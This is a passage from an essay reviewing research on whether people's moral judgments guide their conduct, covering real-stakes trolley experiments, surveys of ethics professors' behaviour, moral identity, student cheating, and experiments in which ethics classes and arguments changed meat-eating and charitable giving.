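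After the shocks, the participants faced the same choice again, with the same three people. About a third switched, and Bostyn says that a participant's first decision did not help predict the second. Two thirds could still have made the same choice twice if one option was much more popular. If 79% chose it in each round, and the second choice had no connection with the first, a third of them would switch.

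Most of the people who switched wanted to spread the pain fairly, so their choices were not inconsistent. By the second round, some of the volunteers had already been shocked while others had been spared. Someone who thinks that one person should suffer instead of two, and also that nobody should suffer twice while others go free, has a reason to redirect the shock the first time and leave it alone the second.

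People's reasons also make the first round harder to interpret. One participant noted that the pair at least had each other, while the single person was already unlucky to be sitting alone. Another didn't want to choose a victim, because "fate has decided who was sitting where". Psychologists usually label redirecting the harm as utilitarian, meaning that it aims at the best overall outcome, and doing nothing as deontological, meaning that it follows a rule against causing harm. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025), a critique of a leading theory of moral judgment, objects to this labelling. For example, the participant who deferred to fate did nothing, but by her own account she was avoiding responsibility rather than following a rule. If she had approved of sacrificing the one person in a hypothetical dilemma, her inaction wouldn't show whether she had abandoned that principle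 or just wanted someone else to apply it.

### Predicting conduct from old answers

Hypothetical answers seem to partly predict real choices years later. Dickinson recruited 301 people who had answered life-or-death trolley problems four or five years earlier and gave them a version in which the trolley destroyed other participants' $1 bonuses. People who had always chosen the fewest deaths were 13 percentage points more likely than the others to always destroy the fewest bonuses. When Dickinson counted only the dilemmas with bonuses on both tracks, the difference fell to 7 points, which chance could more easily explain.

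Some of this connection may have little to do with morality. Several of Dickinson's cases involve no real dilemma. In one, the trolley will destroy three bonuses unless the person diverts it to an empty track. Dickinson classes failing to divert it as an immoral omission, but some people who did this may just have been clicking through 15 similar screens without much thought, and people who do that in one survey probably do it in others. Consistent with this, the personal characteristic that best predicted people's choices was their score on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures how well they resist quick but wrong answers.

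Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2022), in *Prediction of dishonest behavior using the CNI model of moral dilemma judgment*, tested whether answers to moral dilemmas predict a quite different kind of conduct, dishonesty. The study was a registered report, in which researchers submit their predictions and methods for review before collecting data. It measured separately how far people's answers follow moral norms and how far they follow consequences, which the trolley problem does not distinguish. *Beyond Trolleyology* explains that this requires four versions of each dilemma, in which a norm either forbids or requires the act, and the act does either more good than harm or more harm than good. Both tendencies are fairly stable, with correlations above 0.8 between tests a month apart.

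Ng and colleagues predicted that people whose answers followed moral norms more closely would be less dishonest when they could cheat for money, and the results supported this. They also expected people more sensitive to consequences to be more willing to cheat for the greater good, but found no support for this.

The first result makes it hard to dismiss answers to imaginary dilemmas as just talk. But it doesn't show that people's judgments guided their actions, because the dilemmas weren't about cheating on this task. A general respect for rules could produce both the answers and the honesty, much as Campbell thought a single disposition could underlie both what people say and what they do.

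### Asking what is right

A few experiments did measure judgments of right and wrong. *Virtual Morality* (Francis, Howard and colleagues, 2016) used the footbridge version of the trolley problem, in which the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push a large man into its path. Of 20 people who read about it, four called pushing him morally acceptable and two said they would do it. Of 20 others who stood on the bridge in virtual reality, 14 pushed him.

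This large difference may not show a gap between judgment and conduct, because the people who pushed were not the people who had called it unacceptable. Those who pushed had also just practised pushing a virtual object in a control task, and a voice in the simulation told them they could save the five by pushing the man. Most importantly, nobody died. Someone who thinks killing is wrong doesn't contradict herself by shooting a character in a video game, and pushing a computer-generated man with a joystick may be closer to that than to murder. The participants' heart rates rose more than in the control task, so the scene affected them, but many games affect their players too.

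Seeing a situation can also change the judgment itself. Colman and colleagues mention another of their experiments, in which quiz contestants could lose their winnings. Participants judged the same act differently when the case was real than when it was hypothetical. If a person calls an act wrong on paper, finds it acceptable when she sees the situation, and then does it, she has acted on her judgment at the time. Researchers who had recorded only her first judgment would report a gap between judgment and conduct.

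In 2015, Gold, Pulford and Colman published the study that comes closest to testing whether judgments guide choices. They returned to the Ugandan meals and recorded both what participants did and whether they judged it permissible. In one version, participants could save five children's meals by clicking a switch, which took a meal from another child. In the other, they had to drag a photo of that child into the path of the threat. Significantly more people judged the act permissible with the switch than with the photo, but there was no significant difference in how many people did it. Overall, actions also differed significantly from judgments of permissibility, although people's judgments of whether the act was right were related to what they did.

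*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* has a similar result on the side of conduct. Whether participants had to approach the third person or could redirect the shock from a distance had no significant effect on their choices. People generally judge harm done at close quarters more harshly, but in these two studies they didn't clearly avoid it more. (Colman and colleagues rightly warn that failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none.)

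Even so, the 2015 result doesn't establish that people did what they thought was wrong. If 80% of people call the switch permissible, 60% call dragging the photo permissible, and half of the participants act in each version, then everyone who acts could think the act permissible. If 70% act in each version, at least 10% of participants in the photo version must have done something they judged impermissible. The difference between the versions is the same in both cases, so we need to know how many individuals judged the act impermissible and then did it. Someone who thinks the act permissible but doesn't do it hasn't broken any standard, because calling an act permissible only means that one may do it.

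Colman and colleagues suggest that permissibility may be only one of the things people consider when they choose. On this view, the judgment still has some influence, as the connection with judgments of rightness suggests, but it competes with other considerations, such as concern for the five children and reluctance to interfere. This wouldn't be compartmentalisation, in which the judgment plays no part in the choice.

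Of these studies, the 2015 one is the best candidate for a judgment failing to guide a choice, though the failure may be partial. The 2012 shock experiment and the 2018 mouse experiment show that people predict their own behaviour poorly from a short description, and the second round of human shocks shows them responding to something new. FeldmanHall and colleagues could have learned much more about moral judgment by also asking their 20 volunteers, preferably some weeks beforehand and among many other questions, whether it is wrong to keep money that you could spend to spare someone pain.

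## Do people who condemn an act do it less often?

In early 2009 the American philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust sent a survey to 980 professors in five US states. It asked them to rate acts such as eating meat or ignoring students' emails on a nine-point scale from "very morally bad" to "very morally good", and then asked what they did themselves. For some acts the researchers also had public records or ran their own test. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011) reports that 573 people replied, of whom 198 were philosophers specialising in ethics, 208 were other philosophers, and 167 were professors from other departments.

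Professors who judged an act more strictly mostly behaved more strictly too, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the act.

| Stricter view | Measure of conduct | Professors who held it | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating mammals is bad | Said they ate some at their last evening meal | 27% | 47% |
| Paying dues to one's academic society is good (ethicists only) | On the society's membership list | 75% | 52% |
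| Voting regularly is good | Votes per year in state records | about 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Not answering students' emails consistently is bad | Answered test emails | 63% | 61% |

### Emails and dinners

The email results provide the weakest evidence that people who condemn an act do it less often. At least 83% of each group of professors said it was bad not to answer student emails consistently. Schwitzgebel and Rust then sent the professors up to three emails that seemed to come from students, about matters like office hours or declaring a major. Professors who had said that not answering was bad ignored 37% of the emails and the rest ignored 39%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

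Self-reports alone would have made professors' conduct look more consistent with their judgments. Those who more strongly condemned ignoring students' emails also claimed to answer more of them, with a correlation of 0.26. But of 122 who claimed to answer every student and had received all three test emails, only 31% answered all three. Across the sample, claimed and actual replies correlated at just 0.14. The test probably understates how well people know their own conduct, because three emails are a small sample and some professors said later that they had taken "student" to mean one whose name they recognised. Still, many of these professors seem to have broken their own standard while believing that they kept it. They would then have felt no conflict because they were mistaken about their own conduct, without needing to compartmentalise.

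Judgment and conduct were closer for meat. Only twelve professors put regularly eating mammals at the bottom of the scale, and none of them reported eating any at their last evening meal. But although 60% of the ethicists called it bad, only 27% said they ate no mammals at all. Even if all those abstainers condemned it, more than half of the ethicists who condemned eating mammals still ate them.

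Some of these ethicists may not have been going against their judgment. Schwitzgebel and Rust deliberately asked how good or bad an act was, not whether it was permissible. The ethicists' average rating for eating mammals was 4.0, where 5 means neutral and 3 means "somewhat morally bad". A person can think that eating a steak or taking a long hot shower is slightly bad without concluding that she ought not to do it.

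### Stricter views, similar dinners

In the survey, 60% of the ethicists condemned eating mammals, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the professors outside philosophy, and these differences were only borderline statistically significant. These figures alone don't establish that the ethicists' stricter views made no difference to what they ate.

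The figures don't support that conclusion. Among the professors outside philosophy, 23% of those who condemned eating mammals had done so that evening, compared with 51% of the others. If 60% of this group had condemned it, as the ethicists did, instead of 19%, and nothing else had changed, the share eating meat would have fallen from about 45% to about 34%. We should therefore expect the ethicists to differ from them by roughly 11 percentage points. The actual difference was 8 points, and *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) gives a 95% confidence interval from 18.5 points fewer to 2.2 points more. The data are compatible with the ethicists' views affecting what they eat as much as anyone else's do, and also with their having no effect.

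Two other answers suggest that the ethicists did eat a little less meat. They reported 4.1 meals a week with mammal meat, against 5.3 for the professors outside philosophy, and about twice as many of them reported none. It is easier to understate a weekly total than to misreport last night's dinner. Of the professors who reported one such meal a week, 21% had apparently eaten it the evening before, though the expected share is only 14% even for people who eat meat only at dinner. But the three groups understated their meat-eating about equally, so this probably doesn't explain the difference between them.

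The results are harder to explain for female philosophers born in 1960 or later. Of this subgroup, 81% condemned eating mammals, yet 38% had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, almost the same share as everyone else. At least 19% must therefore have condemned eating mammals and done it at that meal. The subgroup was probably only a few dozen people, though, and Schwitzgebel and Rust picked them out because their opinions were so unusual.

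Schwitzgebel and Rust compared ethicists with others on more than eating meat. By 2014 they had 18 measures, from slamming doors at conferences to giving blood, and 15 showed no significant difference. Ethicists looked worse on one. Of the ethics books that were off the shelf at leading libraries, 8.5% were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7% of other philosophy books, though the people who took them may not have been ethicists. Pooling 17 of the measures, the researchers counted a breach in 20.8% of observations of ethicists and 21.1% of observations of other philosophers.

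This is fairly good evidence that a career in ethics doesn't make people behave much better in general. It is weaker evidence about whether judgments guide conduct, because on most of these issues the ethicists' judgments were much the same as everyone else's. Schwitzgebel and Rust also suggest that people who go into ethics might behave worse than average if they reflected less. Experiments that change people's judgments avoid this problem, since they can randomly assign people to reflect.

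### When the judgment follows the vote

The ethicists' conduct seems at first to have matched their views best on voting. The correlation between how good professors thought regular voting was and how often they voted, according to state records, was 0.36 for ethicists, 0.14 for other philosophers and 0.01 for professors outside philosophy. This might suggest that ethicists are better at acting on their principles.

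Schwitzgebel and Rust suggest a less flattering explanation, that ethicists voted as often as they would have anyway and then adjusted their opinions of voting to match. This is the simplest reading of the results, because all three groups voted equally often on average, with the same spread among individuals. If the ethicists' principles had influenced their conduct, we would expect those who valued voting to vote more than they otherwise would have, which should have changed the group's average or spread. A strong correlation between judgment and conduct may therefore mean only that people fit their judgments to their conduct.

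This one result is weak evidence, because the difference between the ethicists and the other philosophers could be due to chance, and the order was reversed on charity. The professors said what percentage of income a typical professor should give to charity and what percentage they had given in 2008. The two answers correlated at 0.33 for ethicists, 0.46 for other philosophers and 0.62 for the other professors. Pooled over all the issues, the correlations between judgment and conduct were 0.20, 0.24 and 0.16 respectively, which are statistically indistinguishable.

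How closely the professors' views on charity tracked their reported giving also depended on the wording of the question. When they instead rated how good it was to give away 10% of one's income, their ratings had no correlation with what they said they gave, as the compatibility principle would predict. Almost everyone can agree that giving 10% is good, but naming the percentage that people like oneself should give is closer to saying what one ought to do.

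### The vegetarian exception

Schoenegger and Wagner (2019), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Again, ethicists behaved no better than other academics on the vast majority of issues. Their opinions were less consistently strict than those of ethicists in the United States, and on some issues they were more lenient than their colleagues. Hou, Ding and Yu later ran a version in mainland China with 368 responses and also found that ethicists behaved no better overall.

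Meat was the exception in the German-language survey. Ethicists condemned eating it more strongly and also reported eating less of it. Schoenegger and Wagner suggest that giving up meat is an effective way to do good and is no longer very hard. In *Why do ethicists eat their greens?*, the philosopher Andrew Sneddon considers a dozen psychological explanations and finds three plausible: general emotional support for the judgment, emotional obstacles to acts that people see as burdensome, and the way people sort themselves and others into social categories. The last has some appeal because "vegetarian" is a recognised identity, with its own menus and social circles, while there is no similar label for people who answer their emails.

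The German-language result may also be less of an exception than it looks. About 30% of the German-speaking ethicists reported eating no mammals, close to the 27% of American ethicists who reported the same nine years earlier. The American survey had already found a difference in the same direction, so the German-language survey may just have detected a difference that the American one was too small to establish. Both surveys relied on what people said they ate.

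### Aiming for average

Perhaps the ethicists who eat meat never aimed to meet their own moral standard. In *Aiming for Moral Mediocrity*, Schwitzgebel (2018) proposes that most people aim to be about as good as their peers. He imagines Max, an ethics professor who tells his class that eating meat is bad, answers all his students' objections, and then goes to the cafeteria for a cheeseburger. Most of Max's peers eat meat too. Deciding that eating meat is bad has lowered his opinion of nearly everyone, including himself, but he still wants to be about as good as they are.

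This would explain Max's lunch without compartmentalisation, since his judgment is fresh in his mind when he joins the queue. The two explanations predict different reactions. If Max compartmentalises, he should be troubled when a student in the queue reminds him of the lecture, and he shouldn't care much what his colleagues eat. If he is aiming for average, the reminder needn't trouble him, but he should start to worry when half his department gives up meat.

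Schwitzgebel supports the proposal with research on how people follow the crowd. In one experiment at Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona, 8% of visitors stole petrified wood on paths where a sign told them that many earlier visitors had taken some. Where a sign asked people not to take any, under a picture of a thief crossed out in red, 1.7% did. These signs differ in more than what they imply about other people, so a third sign, which said that the vast majority of visitors had left the wood alone, is a better comparison. About 5% stole there, which was not significantly different from 8%. Schwitzgebel himself points out that 92% of visitors took nothing even after reading that many others had, so most of them could have been following a fixed rule against stealing.

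His other main support for the idea that people aim to stay near the middle is *moral licensing*, in which people who have just done something good allow themselves to behave a little worse. But *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, a meta-analysis of 115 experiments with 21,770 participants, found that after correction for publication bias, the effect was about half a standard deviation when someone was watching and zero when nobody was. People who wanted to be average for its own sake should also behave a little worse in private. The result looks more like people relying on a good reputation they have just earned.

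A further difficulty is that people generally think they are morally better than average. If they were aiming for the middle, they could save effort by behaving worse. Schwitzgebel answers that a person's aim shows in how she adjusts her behaviour, whatever she says about it. A student who says she is aiming for a B+, gets a C+ and doesn't work any harder was only hoping for a B+. This is reasonable, but it can make the proposal trivial. Most people's conduct is bound to be near the average, so if we infer their aims from their conduct, most people will turn out to be aiming there. To avoid this, we need to see people change their conduct when their peers do.

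The proposal is also hard to test because it can explain away apparent counterexamples. Some people do become vegetarians after hearing the arguments, and Schwitzgebel suggests that they might make up for it by being ruder to their neighbours or ignoring more emails. His own survey included questions about meat and a test of whether people answered emails, so one could check whether the vegetarians answered fewer. Schwitzgebel's later essay, *The Collusion Toward Moral Mediocrity*, makes predictions that are easier to test. If people dislike do-gooders for raising the average, they should resent a colleague who gives up flying for the climate, but not a saint or a stranger from another culture. They should also not mind the colleague's choice if giving up flying would be no sacrifice for them.

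Low moral ambition does seem to be common. In *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, 800 people rated their own traits and said how much they wanted to change each one, and 958 people who knew them well answered the same questions about them. Both groups wanted less change in traits like honesty and compassion than in traits like anxiety and productiveness, even after the researchers allowed for how people already scored. *People Prioritize Well-Being Over Morality in the Context of Self-Improvement* reports three studies that suggest this is because people want to improve the traits they think will make them happier and help them reach their goals, and they expect becoming more moral to help less with either. On this account, Max eats the cheeseburger because he would enjoy it, and he might keep eating cheeseburgers even if his colleagues stopped.

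Schwitzgebel does not think that aiming for average excuses anyone, even if it might seem unfair to ask Max for sacrifices that his colleagues don't make. An insurance adjuster who denies a valid health claim on flimsy grounds acts wrongly even if most adjusters would do the same. Max is committed to a similar view about eating meat, since he has just told his class that it is bad and not merely unusual.

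### Reasons, and the kind of person one is

Psychologists have mostly studied moral judgment by looking at how people reason. The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg interviewed people about dilemmas, such as whether a man called Heinz should steal an expensive drug that is the only way to save his wife's life. Kohlberg sorted their reasons into six stages, from avoiding punishment, through keeping the law, to following general principles of justice. He thought that people went through the stages in the same order and that most never got past the fourth. He also expected reasoning to guide conduct, writing that "he who knows the good chooses the good".

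We can tell little from a person's stage about whether she breaks her own standards, because Kohlberg scored people's reasons, not their verdicts. One person might say that Heinz should steal the drug because the law allows for emergencies, and another that he shouldn't because the law forbids theft. Both are reasoning at the law-and-order stage, but if both then steal something, it may be that only the second has gone against her own judgment.

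The stages can be used to test whether more sophisticated reasoners behave better. The psychologist Augusto Blasi reviewed the research in 1980. According to *Phronesis and the knowledge-action gap in moral psychology and moral education* (Darnell, Gulliford and colleagues, 2019), he reported that moral reasoning accounts for only 10% of the variation in moral behaviour. Since the share of variation is the square of the correlation, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32, roughly the same as the figure of 0.30 for attitudes in general. Stams and colleagues found a similar relationship in 2006 when they combined 50 studies of juvenile delinquents. The delinquents' moral reasoning was about three quarters of a standard deviation below that of other young people, equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.36. But delinquents also differ from their peers in schooling and much else, so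 this relationship may not be entirely due to how they reason.

Blasi thought the missing factor was *moral identity*, the degree to which being a moral person matters to someone's sense of who she is. In his model, a person who judges an act to be right then asks whether she is responsible for doing it. Her answer depends partly on her moral identity, and if it is yes, a desire to be consistent with herself moves her to act. Someone might sincerely agree that cruelty to chickens is wrong but regard it as a matter for farmers and governments. On Blasi's model, she needn't feel inconsistent, because she has never concluded that *she* must do anything.

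Moral identity doesn't predict conduct especially well, though this explanation is plausible for some meat shoppers. Hertz and Krettenauer combined 111 studies in 2016 and found an average correlation of 0.22. If half of a group had strong moral identities and half behaved badly, a correlation of this size would mean that 39% of those with strong identities behaved badly, compared with 61% of the others. The correlation was higher in studies that relied entirely on self-reports, as one would expect if people who like to call themselves moral also like to report good behaviour.

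Another problem with Blasi's model, according to Darnell and colleagues, is that it doesn't explain when a person's moral identity will affect her. Later psychologists have treated identity as a set of ideas stored in memory that come to mind more easily in some situations than in others. A woman could then have a strong moral identity that comes to mind at a charity meeting but hardly ever in a supermarket. That is very close to compartmentalisation, and an average score for how much morality matters to her would not show it. Her wish to be consistent may not help either. In a review of research on the moral self, Leach and Iyer point out that wanting to see oneself as consistent and good can outweigh the desire to improve. Someone who already thinks of herself as kind to animals has a reason not to examine what she buys too closely.

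### Students who cheat

Almost everyone condemns cheating at school or university. In a large American survey that Stephen Davis and colleagues published in 1992, about nine in ten students said that cheating was wrong, but more than half admitted having cheated at school. At least four in ten must therefore have done something they condemned in general.

Students who say that cheating is wrong may not think that their own cheating was wrong. The psychologists Talia Waltzer and Audun Dahl, who interviewed students about times when they had cheated, distinguish how a student perceives the act, how she evaluates it, and what motivates her. A student who copies a friend's lab results may think of this as working together, and not realise that her teacher would call it cheating. She may know it is cheating but think it acceptable this once, because the assignment was pointless or her own equipment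 broke. Or she may think it wrong even in her case, and do it because she is afraid of failing. In all three cases she could say on a survey that cheating is wrong, but only in the last does she act against her judgment of what she is doing.

Surveys that ask only about cheating in general therefore exaggerate the gap. Interviews about a particular act are better, although by the time a researcher asks, a student may have changed her opinion to fit what she did.

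### Would practical wisdom close the gap?

Darnell and colleagues consider the older idea that reasoning, identity and emotion all matter but none is enough alone. *Phronesis*, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, might close the gap. They treat it as a combination of abilities: seeing what a situation calls for, weighing conflicting demands, having a general idea of a good life, and keeping one's emotions in line with one's reasons. The first is the most relevant to compartmentalisation, since a shopper who has it would notice at the meat counter that her views on farming apply there.

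Several abilities together may well predict conduct better than any one of them. If moral reasoning correlates with conduct at 0.32 and moral identity at 0.22, and the two are unrelated to each other, a combined score could correlate with conduct at about 0.39. That would still leave most of the variation in conduct unexplained. Darnell and colleagues aim to describe wisdom clearly enough for psychologists to build a measure of it and test whether it closes the gap between judgment and conduct. They don't claim to have shown that it does.

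*Does Practical Wisdom Solve the Moral Knowledge-Action Gap?* (2026) objects to a model of practical wisdom that Kristjánsson and Fowers have since developed further, because the model makes action a part of wisdom. The paper argues that for Aristotle, practical wisdom ends in *prohairesis*, a reasoned decision, which may not be carried out. A nurse may wisely decide to report a dangerous surgeon and then find that no one at the hospital will listen. The paper therefore recommends paying more attention to the collective and political side of practical wisdom, which affects whether people can carry out their decisions.

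Aristotle's text partly supports both sides. In Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that a person has practical wisdom "not by knowing only but by being able to act", and he denies that a weak-willed person can have it. So he connects wisdom with action more closely than the objection might suggest. But a person can be able to act without acting, and the nurse's failure is not weakness of will.

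The objection also matters for measurement. If "wise" partly means acting on one's judgment, wise people have no gap between judgment and conduct by definition, so a high correlation between the two would not be a discovery. Psychologists would need to measure wisdom without asking people whether they act on their judgments, then check their conduct separately, preferably with something like Schwitzgebel and Rust's emails.

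## Does changing a moral judgment change what people do?

People who condemn eating meat eat somewhat less of it, but they may have lost their taste for meat before they began to condemn it. To find out whether judgments guide conduct, researchers have to change people's judgments, or remind them of ones they already hold, and then see what they do.

Psychologists have run many such experiments on intentions. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) combined 47 tests in which people were randomly assigned to groups and one group formed stronger intentions than the other. Strengthening people's intentions by about two thirds of a standard deviation changed their behaviour by about one third of one. Moral judgments are further removed from behaviour than intentions are, since a person can judge that she ought to do something without intending to do it.

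What an experiment shows about compartmentalisation depends on whether it persuades people or only reminds them of a judgment they already hold. If a reminder changes what a shopper buys, she already held the judgment but wasn't applying it. If it takes a new argument to change what she buys, she probably didn't hold the judgment before, or held it weakly, and compartmentalisation explains less of the gap between judgment and conduct.

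### A class on eating meat

Three philosophers ran the best-known experiment, and they disagreed beforehand about the result. Peter Singer, famous for his arguments against eating meat, and Bradford Cokelet expected students to buy less meat after a class on its ethics. Eric Schwitzgebel, who had found little difference in how ethicists and other professors behave, expected no detectable change.

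In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) studied 1,332 students on four philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. One week, some discussion groups read an essay by James Rachels arguing that the pleasure of eating meat can't justify the suffering of farmed animals. They debated it for 50 minutes and could watch a short film with footage from factory farms. The other groups did the same with an essay by Singer on giving to charity. About a week later, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the others.

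The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. They concentrated on purchases of at least $4.99, about the price of a cheeseburger, to leave out most snacks. Among students who had studied meat, the share of these purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45%. Among the others, it stayed at 52%. Only one student clearly turned vegetarian, so the fall seems to come from many people cutting back a little. The reduction showed no sign of fading over the several weeks with good records.

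In another part of the experiment, students received a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant. Only a third of them used it, and 10% of the users in each group chose a meal without meat. This test was too weak to confirm or contradict the result from the receipts. If the class had reduced the odds of choosing meat by as much as it did in the receipts, the share of voucher meals with meat would have fallen only from 90% to about 87.5%. The voucher data are compatible with a difference of about six percentage points in either direction.

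How students were assigned to groups is a more serious worry. They couldn't have known which topic they would get, but the researchers came close to random assignment only in the spring courses. The teaching assistants chose their own topics, and everyone who taught the ethics of meat was a vegetarian.

### With and without the film

In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) tested whether the film or the vegetarian teachers had produced the result. This time all 730 students read Rachels and discussed the argument, and about half of the groups watched the film first. Most of the teaching assistants ate meat. The share of students who called eating factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37% to 54%, and the film made no detectable difference to their opinions.

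The film may have made a difference to what they bought.

| Group | Purchases with meat, before and after | Purchases of $4.99 or more with meat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Essay, discussion and film | 30%, 21% | 51%, 37% |
| Essay and discussion only | 30%, 25% | 50%, 47% |
| Students not on the courses | 31%, 30% | 52%, 53% |

Without the film, the fall across all purchases was only just statistically significant, and the fall in larger purchases could easily be due to chance. But the researchers had receipts for just 113 of the students, split almost equally between the two versions of the class. That was too few to establish that the film added anything, or that the argument would have been enough without it. They could be more confident that the teachers' own diets didn't explain the fall, because students taught by meat eaters also bought less meat, with a drop from 28% to 23%.

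Students who took the class also answered questionnaires about eating meat and had a chance to pledge to avoid it for a day, while the comparison students, who were outside the courses, did neither. Wood, Conner and colleagues combined 116 tests in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* and found that asking people what they intend or expect to do shifts their conduct by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Some of the fall in the follow-up may therefore have come from the questions. The first experiment avoided this problem because both groups answered the same questions.

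### More than a change of opinion

The change in students' opinions explains little of the change in what they bought. After the class, students who condemned eating meat bought it in 20% of their purchases, compared with 26% for those who didn't. If 17 in every 100 students came to condemn eating meat, and then bought it as rarely as the others who condemned it, the overall share of purchases with meat would fall by about one percentage point. It actually fell by almost seven. For purchases of $4.99 or more, the same calculation gives a fall of about 2.5 points, but the actual fall was nine.

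This calculation is crude because it treats a student who went from strong to slight disagreement as unchanged, and some students may have agreed with the essay just to please the researchers. Still, the first experiment is consistent with it. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical correlated only weakly (−0.13) with the share of meat purchases.

Something else must have contributed, and one possibility Schwitzgebel and colleagues mention is close to compartmentalisation. A student might already have believed that eating factory-farmed meat was wrong, and the class might have led her to act on that belief by making a definite plan, such as ordering the vegetarian option at lunch the next day. But she might also have started to find ham disgusting, or noticed that several people she liked were trying to give up meat, and neither would require a moral judgment.

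We could learn more from the students who condemned eating meat before the class, since they already accepted its conclusion. If they cut back as much as the newly persuaded students, the class probably worked partly as a reminder. But only about 40 of the 113 students with receipts would have been in this group, too few for a reliable comparison. The pandemic then closed the campus restaurants and ended the researchers' plan to follow purchases for a year or more.

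### Three years of lunches

Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante (2023) followed students for years in *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years*. They randomly assigned economics classes at Occidental College in Los Angeles to hear a 50-minute talk about meat or one about economic inequality, then tracked 213 students through about 103,000 meals. Compared with the others, students who heard the talk about meat became 5.6 percentage points less likely to choose meat.

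The difference was 4.6 points in the first year and 9.7 in the third. Much of this growth occurred because students in their final year, who hadn't responded to the talk, soon graduated. Among the 145 students who bought meals in all three years, the difference grew only from 7.5 points to 9.7. Jalil and colleagues found no significant change over the years in the talk's effect on meat-eating overall.

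Researchers disagree somewhat about how well the effect lasted at first. In their follow-up, Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe the first year's data as a fall from 58% to 54%, followed by a slow return to roughly the old level. In a later analysis that adjusts for the individual student, the date and the time of day, Jalil and colleagues find a clear effect in each year. Because they assigned whole classes, and only ten of them, one unusual class could affect the result more than the number of meals suggests.

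The trial shows that students' eating habits can change for years after a single talk, so habit alone is a poor explanation for the gap. It is weaker evidence about moral judgment. The speaker spent about 25 minutes on climate change and 20 on health, handed out a list of plant-based meals, and ended by urging the students to eat less meat. A student who cut back because she was worried about heart disease would have counted as a success, whatever her moral views.

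A more purely moral message did worse. For *Changing Hearts and Plates*, Haile, Jalil and colleagues (2021) handed out pamphlets about animal welfare on a college campus and examined about 200,000 meals. The pamphlets had no significant long-term effect overall. Within the first semester, men chose poultry and fish slightly less often and women chose beef slightly less often, by about two percentage points in each case. These differences could be due to chance, since dividing the results by sex, semester and type of meat makes false positives more likely. But students may not have read the pamphlets, so the result doesn't show that concern for animals is a weaker motive than concern for health or the climate.

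### Arguments for giving

In experiments on charity, people usually have less time to forget an argument, because they decide how much to give minutes after reading it. Even so, Schwitzgebel and two colleagues repeatedly failed to write an argument that raised donations, although moving stories about children did. *Engaging Charitable Giving* (Schwitzgebel, McVey and May, 2022) reports four experiments in which every version with a story tended to raise giving, but only some versions with an argument did. Where an appeal worked, people gave about $1 more, out of $10, than those who read an unrelated or neutral text. The money was imaginary in the first experiment, and in the others each person had a one in ten chance of receiving it.

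Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman then offered a prize for an argument that worked. They received 90 entries. In the winning one, Matthew Lindauer and Singer asked readers what they would pay to save their own child from going blind. Schwitzgebel and colleagues later tested all 90 on about 9,000 people, who again had a one in ten chance of winning $10. In the preliminary results on Schwitzgebel's blog, The Splintered Mind (2024), the most successful argument led people to pledge $4.88 on average, compared with $3.40 for the rest. With only about 100 readers for each argument, the top result among 90 equally good arguments would be about 70 cents above the average by luck alone, so the most successful argument's real advantage is probably smaller.

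Some of these arguments are partly reminders. The most successful one began with a judgment almost everyone accepts, that we should save a child drowning in a shallow pond in front of us. It then argued that a distant child matters just as much. Six arguments that moved from a nearby person to distant ones raised $3.85 on average, compared with $3.38 for the other 84. A reader persuaded by such an argument may have applied an old judgment to a new case, so it is hard to say whether the argument reminded her of something or taught her something new.

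Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, also asked people about their moral views. They told American adults that they might win $100 and asked how much of it they would give away. People who first read a version of the pond argument promised $41.83 on average, while those who read nothing promised $35.66. People who saw an appeal with a photo of a child promised $45.51, which was not significantly more than those who read the argument. The evidence that the argument increased promised donations is weaker than these averages suggest, because the researchers used a one-tailed test, which checks for an effect in only one direction. An ordinary two-tailed comparison of the argument group with the group that read nothing gives a probability of about 0.06 of a difference this large arising by chance.

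The argument made no detectable difference to how strongly people agreed that they had a moral responsibility to help children in severe poverty (the average rating was 3.34 with the argument and 3.28 without it). If the extra donations are real, the argument may have worked by making people act on a responsibility they already accepted. But people rated their responsibility after deciding what to give, so they may have adjusted the rating to fit. The argument might also have worked just by making them think about poor children for a few minutes.

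Arguments can fail or even have the opposite effect. After the 2017 classes in California, students who had read Singer's essay on charity were slightly less likely than the others to plan to avoid spending large sums on luxuries. In an online experiment reported in *Moral suasion and charitable giving* (Balafoutas and Rezaei, 2022), messages about consequences or duties made people more likely to donate, but messages about virtue or self-interest didn't. *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving* (Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath, 2025) still calls the evidence on rational appeals inconclusive. *The Behavioral Impact of Moral Appeals* (2026), a meta-analysis of many kinds of moral message, calls the evidence on behaviour mixed.

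### Asking and recalling

A reminder can change behaviour without containing an argument. In the experiments in *Increasing altruistic and cooperative behaviour with simple moral nudges*, people answered a question just before choosing, such as what they thought was the morally right thing to do. In one experiment, this raised donations to humanitarian organisations by 44%. But Balafoutas and Rezaei found that simply telling people to donate had no effect. People may respond better to their own opinion than to someone else's instruction, though they can also infer from the question what the researcher hopes to see.

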